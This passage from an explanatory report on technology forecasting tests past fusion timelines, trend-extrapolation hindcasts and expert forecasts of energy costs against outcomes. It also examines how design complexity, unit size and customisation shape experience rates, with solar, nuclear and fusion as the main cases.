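Official forecasts for fusion usually depended on funding, which makes them hard to score. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran American energy research, published a plan with five levels of funding. The planners projected a demonstration power plant in 1990 at the highest level and in 2005 with a moderately growing budget. They warned that practical fusion might never arrive at the lowest level, which provided steady support with no timetable.

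| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet programme, early 1970s | breakeven by 1978 | no tokamak had reached it by August 2026 |
| American plan of 1976, highest funding | demonstration plant in 1990 | Congress never provided the money |
| American plan of 1976, moderate funding | demonstration plant in 2005 | Congress never provided the money |
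| Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, 1980 | demonstration plant by 2000 | Congress passed the Act but did not fund it |
| Presidential advisory panel, 1995 | demonstration plant by 2025, for about $645 million a year | Congress provided about $300 million a year |
| ITER schedule, 2009 | deuterium–tritium fuel in about 2022 | now due in 2039 |

Fusion always seems to be a few decades from success, and many researchers answer jokes about this by saying that nobody ever paid for the plan. Budget figures support this claim. American spending on magnetic fusion peaked at almost $900 million a year in 2008 dollars, around the time of the Act, and fell to about a third of that by the mid-1990s. This was less than even the lowest option in the 1976 plan, so the forecast that applied was "perhaps never", which has been right so far.

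Meade lists the machines that might have extended the curve. The Energy Department cancelled one in 1984 because it would have cost $1.7 billion. In 1989 it withdrew the Compact Ignition Tokamak, which was smaller and cheaper, because nobody could guarantee that the plasma would ignite. A larger version was dropped in 1991. Using later knowledge, Meade calculates that the Compact Ignition Tokamak would have reached a Q of 35 for an estimated $700 million. Officials in 1989 did not have that knowledge, and Meade was hardly neutral, since he later led the design of a similar machine. Still, if he is even roughly right, the record would have kept rising through the 1990s.

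It is much less likely that the full budget would have delivered the promised dates, because fusion projects that did get their money were late too. Governments paid for TFTR, JET and JT-60 when budgets were generous, and more than a decade after construction began their best gain was 0.63. ITER has had far more money than any earlier tokamak, and it is at least 17 years behind its 2009 schedule. The cuts probably explain why nothing followed JET and TFTR in the 1990s. With full funding, a demonstration plant would probably have come earlier than it now will, but well after 1990 or 2000.

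The cuts came because oil became cheap again in the 1980s and members of Congress grew tired of a programme whose goal stayed 25 years away. Unlike chipmakers, fusion researchers had no sales to pay for the next step, so they had to ask for a larger sum each time.

### How lasers passed breakeven

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The inside of the cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a fuel capsule the size of a peppercorn. The American nuclear weapons programme paid for NIF because its shots help scientists check their understanding of bombs without testing one.

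Laser fusion had its own history of optimistic forecasts. According to Meade, idealised calculations in the late 1960s suggested that a laser pulse of 1 kilojoule would reach breakeven. Experiments over the next two decades raised the requirement to megajoules. When NIF opened in 2009, its planners expected to begin trying for ignition in 2010 and to reach a gain of 10 to 20. The first shot to pass breakeven came in December 2022, with about 2 megajoules of laser light and a gain of 1.5. The delay was not due to a lack of money. In April 2025 another shot released 8.6 megajoules, for a gain of 4.13.

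NIF's gain was 0.03 in 2017 and still 0.03 at the end of 2019, then rose to 0.09 in February 2021 and 0.69 that August. This was not exponential growth, and extending the trend of the preceding years would not have predicted the jump.

The jump happened because ignition is a threshold. Fusion makes fast helium nuclei, and if the hot centre of the capsule is dense enough, they stop inside it and heat it further. The burn then spreads into the colder fuel around the centre. A slightly better implosion can therefore release many times as much energy.

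Past that threshold the triple product stops being informative, as two NIF shots show:

| Date | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| August 2021 | 1.6 × 10²² | 1.3 | 0.69 |

The second shot released about 25 times as much energy as the first, with a slightly lower triple product. Once the fuel ignites, the gain depends on how much of the surrounding layer burns, which the triple product does not measure. A capsule that burns well also blows apart sooner, which shortens its confinement time. For this reason, Wurzel and Hsu end NIF's triple-product curve at the August 2021 shot and plot gain instead.

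A gain of 4.13 is still far too low for a power plant. It is the ratio of fusion energy to laser energy, and the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to make 2 megajoules of light. The best of these shots therefore released about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew. A power plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day.

### A smaller machine with stronger magnets

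Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is trying to get around the size problem with stronger magnets. The pressure a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of the field's strength. At a fixed temperature, doubling the field therefore allows four times the density and 16 times the fusion power per cubic metre. The company's magnets use newer superconductors that keep working in much stronger fields than ITER's superconductors can.

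Its test machine, SPARC, has a top field of 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 in ITER. On the scaling above, that allows about 28 times as much fusion power per cubic metre. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected density four times ITER's and a confinement time about a fifth as long, so SPARC should have a triple product similar to ITER's even though it is the size of an existing mid-sized tokamak.

These are projections, and the most recent news about SPARC comes mostly from its builder, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), posted on the company's blog in August 2026, reports that CFS had tested 13 of the main magnets and would start operating SPARC "in coming months". The company designed the machine for a Q above 10 and says this leaves a comfortable margin for passing 1. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises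 a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company has raised $4 billion, by its own count about 30% of all the money fusion companies have ever raised. CFS plans to deliver power from its first commercial plant, ARC, in the early 2030s.

The margin may well be real, because SPARC is a tokamak and physicists understand tokamaks far better than they did in 1976. But TFTR's designers were also confident until experiments in 1981 showed how strongly heating spoils confinement. In June 2026 the company published a set of papers on ARC's design, which it said "confirm" that the plant will produce more electricity than it uses. Some outside researchers want to see results from a working reactor first (Gibney 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*).

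Even if SPARC reaches its projected 6 × 10²¹ in 2027, fusion would not return to its earlier trend. The tokamak record would have risen eightfold in 32 years, doubling about every 11 years.

Private investors are now paying for the next data point. Fusion companies raised almost $4.5 billion in the year to mid-2026, 70% more than in the year before, according to an industry survey described in Physics World. Of the 65 companies surveyed, 71% expected the first plant to sell electricity by the 2030s. These companies depend on investors' confidence, so their dates deserve at least as much suspicion as the government's did. Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion, a fusion company valued at $15.5 billion, had by September 2026 begun to hedge on when it would sell electricity.

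### A measure of economic gain

A machine could reach a Q of 20 and still lose money. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (Whyte, Lo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called economic gain, which is a plant's income divided by its costs. It depends on ten quantities, including the price of energy, the cost of parts and the durability of the wall around the plasma.

All the energy has to leave through that wall, so they calculate everything per square metre of it. The yearly income from one square metre, in millions of dollars, is

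0.00876 × price × p × U × η

where the price is in dollars per megawatt-hour, p is the fusion power passing through the square metre in megawatts, η is the share of it that the plant sells, and U is the fraction of the time that the plant runs. U is less than 1 because fusion damages the wall, and the plant has to shut down while workers replace it:

U = 1 ÷ (1 + t × p ÷ X)

Here t is the replacement time in years, and X is the energy, in megawatt-years, that a square metre of wall can take before it fails.

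Suppose that X is 10, a replacement takes half a year, energy sells for $80 per megawatt-hour and the plant sells 30% of its fusion energy. At 2 megawatts per square metre, the wall lasts five years and the plant runs 91% of the time. Doubling the power shortens the wall's life to two and a half years. Income rises by 83%, but the plant also replaces the wall 83% more often. Whatever the fusion power, the plant earns about $2.1 million from each square metre of wall before it wears out, and that sum has to cover a new piece of wall and its share of the plant's other costs. A tougher wall material would raise that sum directly.

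Whyte and colleagues call an economic gain of at least 1 "necessary, but insufficient", since their model leaves out some costs. The model also describes a mature plant with a steady income, and the first plants will probably be more expensive than later ones. Tang, Noll and colleagues, in *Nuclear energy*, expect fusion plants to have low experience rates, meaning that their costs would fall slowly as more are built.

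## How well have past trends predicted later progress?

Researchers have used hindcasts to test how long ordinary trends last, which the famous cases can't show. They make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting date and dozens of technologies gives thousands of forecasts with known errors.

### Hindcasts for dozens of technologies

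Nagy and colleagues ran the first large test in 2013. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to memory chips. They fitted six formulas, including the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law, to the early part of each record and used them to forecast the rest.

In the study, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after twenty. Wright's law was the most accurate formula, with the generalised Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and the costs of beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to predict. One formula combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well, but because the records were short, its extra term mostly fitted noise, and it forecast so badly that the researchers left it out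 of the final comparison.

Farmer and Lafond used a similar collection but based each forecast on only six years of prices. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this well.

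Forecasts also improved when they used more years of past data. If growth rates had kept changing, the older data would have made the forecasts less accurate. Some trends in the collection did break, and the measured errors include the errors from those breaks.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

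Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The last term, n, is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar modules μ is about −0.10 and K about 0.15, so a typical shock is bigger than a typical year's progress. Prices should therefore rise in about one year in four, even though the long-run trend is steeply down.

The usual alternative to a random walk is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past prices. In that approach, the price is expected to return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price.

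Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. She can go wrong in two ways. One is that new shocks will arrive. There will be τ of them, each with a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up to τK². She may also have the drift wrong. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and she applies the mistake again in each of the τ years. That multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ². Altogether,

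variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record. For a 20-year forecast, the first term is 20 however much data there is, while the second falls from 80 with five yearly changes in the record to 10 with forty. More data therefore help a lot with long forecasts, but only by shrinking the second term.

This simple version predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Shocks tend to carry over, so a good year often follows another, and they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a carry-over term and set it to 0.63 because that value matched the errors. When they estimated it from the price records, the average was only about 0.25. They admit the model is probably not quite right, and changes in the drift may account for some of the extra error.

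Faster progress is also less predictable. Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year, with a K of 0.24, while American milk prices fell by 2% a year, with a K of 0.02.

### An error band for solar modules

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes as data. The middle forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or $0.15 per watt. The bracket in the formula is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8, which the carry-over raises to about 47. The standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √47, or 1.03. Since the error is in logarithms, one standard deviation means a factor of e^1.03, or 2.8, in either direction.

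| Year | Years ahead | Middle forecast | 68% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | $0.45 | $0.27 to $0.76 | $0.16 to $1.29 |
| 2023 | 10 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The top of the 95% range for solar module prices hardly changes over time, because the range widens about as fast as the middle forecast falls. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

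Our World in Data gives a 2019 price of $0.377, or about $0.34 in 2013 dollars. This is below the middle forecast in the 2019 row but well within the 68% range. It only mildly supports the method, because the top of that range was almost three times the bottom.

### What the datasets leave out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, petrol, maize and Brazilian ethanol, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster halfway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop. The error formula therefore describes technologies that kept improving, and it probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are.

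The remaining technologies are an odd sample. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 as chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil embargo raised the price of the raw material for many plastics. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues used nearly the same collection in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They warned of "a strong sample bias" because the records come from published studies of experience curves, and people are more likely to publish such a study when the data show a curve.

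The hindcasts leave out ideas that never became products, such as molecular assemblers and fusion power plants, because these have no unit cost to track. They also include few technologies in decline, as Nagy and colleagues found few cases in which yearly production fell much. The hindcasts therefore show only that if people already make and sell something, and it has been getting cheaper for years, it will probably keep getting cheaper at about the same rate. They don't help in judging whether a proposed technology will ever reach that stage.

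The formula can still give a rough idea of how surprising a stall should be. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had used it to predict fusion's triple product in 2026, even though the triple product is not a cost and 31 years is further ahead than the main tests went. The tokamak record had grown by about 50% a year since 1969, and the uneven gaps between records imply yearly shocks of around 0.65. The middle forecast would have been a 300,000-fold rise, with a 95% range from about 6-fold to more than 10-billion-fold. The record did not rise at all, which is just outside that range, but the range was too wide to help anyone plan a power plant.

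### Why the two laws forecast equally well

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues compared the generalised Moore's law with Wright's law on 51 technologies. When one law's forecast was too optimistic, the other's nearly always was too, by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but its forecasts used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

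The two laws agree when cumulative production grows exponentially, which it usually does even if yearly production is erratic. Cumulative production is a running total, so one unusual year barely changes it. For styrene, a raw material for plastics, the growth rate typically varied by about 9 percentage points for yearly production but by less than one for cumulative production.

Anyone who uses Wright's law also has to decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Even with the same experience rate, forecasts of their cost differ materially depending on whether makers in different regions, or of different designs, are assumed to learn from each other.

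### American factories in the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the American war production mentioned earlier to separate the effects of time and experience on costs. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and their orders rose very fast, levelled off and then fell. Ford, for example, began building one model of armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work each car took kept falling.

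They then estimated this equation for hundreds of products:

change in log cost = a + b × change in log cumulative production

Here a measures the effect of time and b measures the effect of experience. The study found that both mattered in all three of its datasets.

| Data | Share of the cost decline due to time | Cost decline per doubling of cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle, 152 monthly records | 33% | 14% |
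| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the army | 54% | 7% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience mattered in "roughly similar proportions". This is the best available evidence that production itself lowers costs, and that it explains only part of their decline.

The contract prices are the weakest of the three datasets. When the researchers gave each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate. These time trends also include everything unrelated to a product's own output, such as better machine tools or ideas from other industries. The researchers had no product-level figures on research spending, so they could not say how much it contributed. Wartime factories mostly made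 huge numbers of a fixed design, whereas makers of chips and solar modules keep changing theirs.

If the split is even, the price in the earlier example, where solar capacity takes ten years to double, falls by about 55%, compared with 73% under the generalised Moore's law and 24% under Wright's law. A government that subsidised solar panels would then speed up a decline that would partly have happened anyway.

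### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

Most technology forecasts come from experts rather than formulas. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that they judged about 45% accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of such forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that this many would come true, which would make them hugely overconfident.

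The experts gave the best ratings to predictions such as widespread business use of computers and television broadcasts from satellites to homes. They gave the worst ratings to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the predictions in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or fewer in every other field.

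Albright credits this to computing trends that were already visible in 1967 and then continued. Falling costs also let more people experiment with computers, which helped keep the trends going. His explanation fits the hindcasts, since Kahn and Wiener did best where they had a measured trend to rely on. But it rests on a single field, and a prediction that business would use computers was also easier to get right than one about hibernation.

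The economist John Kay drew a gloomier lesson from the same book in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that anyone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and that only in electronics would they have expected too little. Kay was writing about new products and ways of life, while Farmer and Lafond measured the cost of existing products, so his argument need not contradict the small bias they found. Some of the innovations Kahn and Wiener expected also failed for lack of demand. Kay gave the example of automated grocery shops, which were technically feasible but unwanted.

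Reviews of military forecasts are more favourable. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 1990s predictions about the weapons of 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), written for the NATO Defense College, put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Lin (2026), by contrast, describes persistent optimism about new technology in the American armed forces and attributes it partly to programme managers, who have a reason to promise too much when they want money.

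These findings can both be true, because it is easier to predict that armies will use more drones by 2020 than when a particular drone will be ready and what it will cost. As with Kurzweil's predictions, a percentage of correct forecasts means little unless one knows how hard they were to get right. Some forecasts are too vague to fail. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the example "robotics will become more important", which almost any later development would seem to confirm.

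### Experts against trend models on energy costs

A fairer test has experts and models forecast the same quantity. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) did this for the costs of six energy technologies. The experts had given best guesses and ranges in surveys. The models were versions of the two cost laws, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. The study compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts were made.

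In a comparison of cost forecasts for six related technologies, the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by a research institute that took part. The experts' ranges were generally narrower, which suggests that the experts were overconfident. The researchers warn that results for six related technologies in one period cannot show that models are better in general.

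Both methods were also too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Wind power shows how this can happen. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that in the five years to about 2020, the cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 35 to 46% for each doubling of experience, two to four times the long-term rate. Experts surveyed in 2015 had not expected this, and extending the long-term trend would not have predicted it either.

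Extending the new, faster trend would have been no safer. By December 2023, offshore wind projects in Britain and the United States were failing to find bidders or being cancelled, and the costs of solar and onshore wind projects had risen moderately. The environmental group CATF (2023) blamed the failures on planners who had committed to one specific forecast. Even so, *Clean technology cost projections* finds many projections for solar power and batteries too pessimistic.

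Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades experts forecast that American nuclear power would cost about a third of what it did. Extending the trend would have been better here too, since nuclear costs were rising. Trend models have an advantage in such cases because an interest in selling a reactor or winning a grant can bias an expert's forecast.

New technologies have no past trend to extend, so forecasters have to ask experts about them. Asking about the technology itself may work better than asking about its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method where experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Forecasters then use the records of older technologies to convert these ratings into experience rates. When the method was tested on onshore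 wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

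## Which traits of a technology make its costs fall quickly?

In the hindcasts, errors varied far more between technologies than between formulas. Knowing the kind of technology therefore helps a forecaster more than choosing the right formula. Solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, while American nuclear power became more expensive. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by how strongly a technology's parts depend on each other, how large each unit is and how much engineers have to adapt it to each site. If they are right, these traits could help forecast the cost of technologies that have no price history yet.

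### Why interdependent parts slow progress

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, describe a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component forces changes in the others that depend on it, as a new engine might need a new gearbox. Call the number of components that change together d, including the first one. Progress in the model happens by trial and error:

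1. An inventor picks a component at random.
2. She replaces it and the d − 1 components that depend on it, and each replacement has a random new cost.
3. If the new set costs less in total than the old one, she keeps it. Otherwise she goes back to the old set.

In the simplest case, a component affects nothing else, so d is 1, and a replacement is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. If the component now costs 0.1, a new attempt has a 10% chance of beating it, and that chance falls to 5% once the cost has halved to 0.05. The average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it takes nine attempts to reach a tenth of the maximum and 99 to reach a hundredth.

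When two components depend on each other, a cheap replacement for one is not enough if the replacement for the other is too expensive. If each component costs 0.1 now, the two new costs must total less than 0.2, which happens only 2% of the time. The table extends the calculation to larger groups. Its last column gives the experience rate, assuming that the number of attempts grows in proportion to cumulative production.

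| Components that change together (d) | Chance of success when each costs 0.1 | Chance when each costs 0.05 | Experience rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.056% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.0067% | 16% |

Halving the costs divides the chance of success by 2^d. Each halving therefore takes 2^d times as many attempts as the one before, which gives a formula of the same form as Wright's law:

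cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. It is 1 in the example above and larger if cheap versions are rarer. When γ × d is 3, costs fall by about 21% per doubling, close to the 20% that studies of real technologies often report.

Having more components makes the slow start last longer but does not affect the long-run rate. In this model, a machine with a thousand parts that engineers can improve one at a time will eventually improve faster than a machine with ten parts that all have to change together.

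In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can get cheaper when an inventor redesigns it or another component that affects it, so its progress depends on whichever of these redesigns is easiest. The component whose easiest redesign is harder than any other component's limits how fast the whole technology's cost falls, because it makes up a growing share of the total cost as the others get cheaper.

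McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components tied as the slowest to improve, and the total cost fell smoothly. In another, a single component was much harder to improve than the rest, so costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly when that component improved. Two technologies with the same long-run rate can therefore have very different histories, and a short record of the second kind of technology would be a poor basis for a forecast.

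The model simplifies a lot by assuming that inventors try things at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, that the links between components never change, and that every cost can fall towards zero, which is impossible for a part that needs a fixed amount of steel. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) also criticises this model and its predecessors for ignoring the exchange between science and technology.

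McNerney and colleagues proposed a test but did not carry it out. It would compare products' cost histories with the charts engineers already draw of which parts of a product affect which others. But nobody has a good way to measure γ separately, and the value of d depends on how finely the chart divides the product. A car's electrical system, for example, can count as one component or as hundreds.

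### Complexity, customisation and unit size

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt reviewed the published experience rates of low-carbon technologies. They compared 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, and attributed the differences to design complexity and the need for customisation.

A highly complex technology is very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so improving the design takes a long time. Customisation also slows progress, because when engineers have to redesign each unit for its site, less of what they learn on one project applies to the next.

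Malhotra and Schmidt warn that forecasters may overestimate how fast complex or customised technologies will get cheaper worldwide, because the existing rates come from small local markets. They also admit that researchers measure complexity and customisation in different ways, and they call for a replicable method. The lack of one is a serious gap. Researchers already knew that solar modules had become cheap and nuclear plants had not, so without a fixed scale they could easily rate a technology as complex because its costs had failed to fall. The geothermal study described in the previous section at least checked such ratings against the later costs of wind and solar power.

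Unit size is easier to measure. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared the experience rates of energy technologies with their unit size in megawatts. It calculated the rates first in the usual way, by tracking cost against cumulative capacity, which mixes the savings from building more units with the savings from building bigger ones. It then tracked cost against the number of units built, which removes the effect of size.

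Small technologies learned faster on both measures. In each case, unit size accounted for 33% of the variation between technologies, leaving most of it unexplained. The published statistics imply samples of about 30 technologies for the first measure and 15 for the second. Nuclear power and the equipment that removes sulphur from power-station smoke had negative learning rates, meaning their costs rose.

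One likely reason costs fall faster for technologies built in small units is that manufacturers get more chances to experiment. A typical solar factory in 2012 could make 1,000 megawatts of modules a year, or about 3.35 million modules. A single nuclear reactor might have the same capacity. The factory can change its process and compare the results within a week, while a reactor builder may wait ten years to try the next idea, and a mistake could cost billions.

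Unit size is also partly a stand-in for complexity. Wilson and colleagues found that, among devices that use energy, the more expensive ones had many more parts. Large size and complexity are therefore not two independent reasons to expect slow progress.

Making units larger can also lower a technology's costs for decades, as long as the bigger units remain practical to build. Wilson and colleagues cite a study of American coal power which found that building larger plants explained almost three-quarters of the cost reduction between 1908 and 1970.

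Experience rates don't capture progress made before the first sale. In 2015 Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance had improved substantially without commercial production. They attributed the gains to deliberate research, which produced new materials, better processes and smaller features. The triple product of tokamaks also rose for decades, although nobody had a fusion plant to sell. So a technology can improve quickly without customers if somebody funds the research. But progress in a laboratory measure is weak evidence of how fast the finished product will get cheaper.

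### Solar modules and nuclear reactors

Studies that break costs into causes can show more than a correlation. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, asked why the cost of making a solar module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They began with an equation for what a module costs. In simplified form, with all costs counted per cell, it is

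cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per cell × yield)

Yield is the share of production that is good enough to sell. Each part of the equation depends on things engineers can measure, such as the thickness of the silicon or the size of the factory.

Many of these factors changed at once and multiply each other's effects, which makes it hard to divide up the savings. Kavlak and colleagues do this by multiplying the logarithm of each change by an average of the costs it affects. For example, the share of sunlight that modules turned into electricity rose from 8% in 1980 to 13% in 2001. The natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49, and the affected costs averaged about $12.30 per watt by their method, so better efficiency saved about $6 of the total fall of $25.

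| Cause of the cost reduction | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per cell | 15% | 8% |
| Larger cells | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

No single cause explains even a quarter of the decline over the whole period. Manufacturers could use thinner silicon one year, cheaper glass the next and a bigger factory after that. As savings from one source became less important, savings from another grew, as those from factory size did after 2001. This looks like the case in the McNerney model where few components have to change together, although the causes weren't completely independent. Larger cells, for instance, can lower the yield.

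The breakdown also shows that "learning" is a misleading name for what an experience rate measures. The higher yield, which Kavlak and colleagues attribute mainly to repeated routine production, contributed only 7% of the cost decline. The gains in efficiency, cell size and silicon use, which they attribute mainly to research and development, contributed almost half.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of data on American nuclear power, including the construction costs of 107 plants. They found that later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first one, whereas an experience curve would predict that they cost less.

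More than half of the increase in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, rather than from the standard reactor hardware. The containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explain only part of that increase.

Eash-Gates and colleagues argue that nuclear construction costs depended heavily on conditions that changed from site to site and over time. Two utilities could order the same reactor and still have to organise quite different building projects. A solar manufacturer, by contrast, does most of its work indoors, with the same machines every day. Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest designing reactors that need less bulk material and can be built with more automation, which would make building a reactor a little more like making a solar module.

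Design complexity alone can't explain why nuclear power became more expensive. In the McNerney model, costs never rise, because the inventor rejects every change that would increase them. Greater complexity can therefore almost stop costs from falling, but it can't raise them. Reactor costs rose partly because of changes that builders couldn't reject, such as new safety rules and difficult sites.

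### An estimate for fusion plants

In a 2026 study, Tang and colleagues used interviews with experts to assess fusion on all three traits. They judged that plants using either of the two leading approaches, magnets or lasers, would be large, extraordinarily complex and intermediate in their need for customisation. Other technologies with these traits have had experience rates of 2 to 8%. Existing cost projections for fusion had assumed 8 to 20%, a range Tang and colleagues call "highly arbitrary".

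These percentages may look fairly similar, but they lead to completely different futures. If the experience rate is e, the number of doublings needed to halve the cost is

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − e)

The table gives the results for both ends of the two ranges, and for 23%, which is close to the rate for solar modules.

| Experience rate | Doublings to halve the cost | Growth in cumulative production | Cost after ten doublings |
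|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 | 21 billion-fold | 82% |
| 8% | 8.3 | 320-fold | 43% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 9-fold | 11% |
| 23% | 2.7 | 6-fold | 7% |

If every fusion plant is the same size as the first, an 8% rate would halve the cost after about 320 plants, three times the number of American reactors in the nuclear study. At a 2% rate, halving the cost would take 21 billion plants, so it would never happen in practice.

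If cumulative fusion capacity instead doubled about every two years, as solar capacity did, halving the cost would take about five and a half years at a learning rate of 23%, 17 years at 8% and 71 years at 2%. Even that growth rate is optimistic for fusion, because each new plant is a large construction project, while solar companies could expand by adding production lines.

The cost of the first plant also matters. If its electricity cost four times as much as a competitor's, the cost would have to halve twice to match it. That would take about 74 plants at an experience rate of 20% and about 100,000 at 8%. Tang and colleagues expect fusion's initial costs to be high, so they question whether it will be viable in future net-zero energy systems. They want investors and energy modellers to use lower experience rates.

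Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so the estimate relies on analogies between hypothetical designs and existing machines. The eventual plants may be smaller or simpler than today's experts imagine. If fusion is more complex than anything in the historical records, the method also has to extrapolate beyond its data. Fusion could also do worse than the 2% at the low end of the range, since American nuclear plants had a negative experience rate.

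Lingxi Tang, the study's first author, told the IET, a British engineering institution, that the study was the first to give an "evidence-backed range" for fusion plants. This is a reasonable defence, because every forecast of fusion's costs has to rely on some analogy. A modeller who assumes 20% is in effect comparing fusion with solar modules, but a fusion plant has much more in common with a nuclear reactor. The study's range is a better starting assumption than the old one, but it is too wide to give a date, and there is no more reason to trust 8% than 2%.

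Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, find that separating the effects of learning and unit size explains the costs of power technologies better than a single experience rate does. They warn that a single rate may underestimate cost declines for new technologies. If the first fusion plants are the wrong size, developers could save money by changing the size as well as by learning from repetition.

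Developers can also try to change these traits. Tang and colleagues recommend looking for alternative fusion designs with more potential to get cheaper, and some companies say they are doing this. In *A practical, affordable, scalable approach to fusion power*, for example, Pacific Fusion promises "modular, mass-manufactured" systems. The company has not yet built a power plant, so its plan is not evidence against the estimate.

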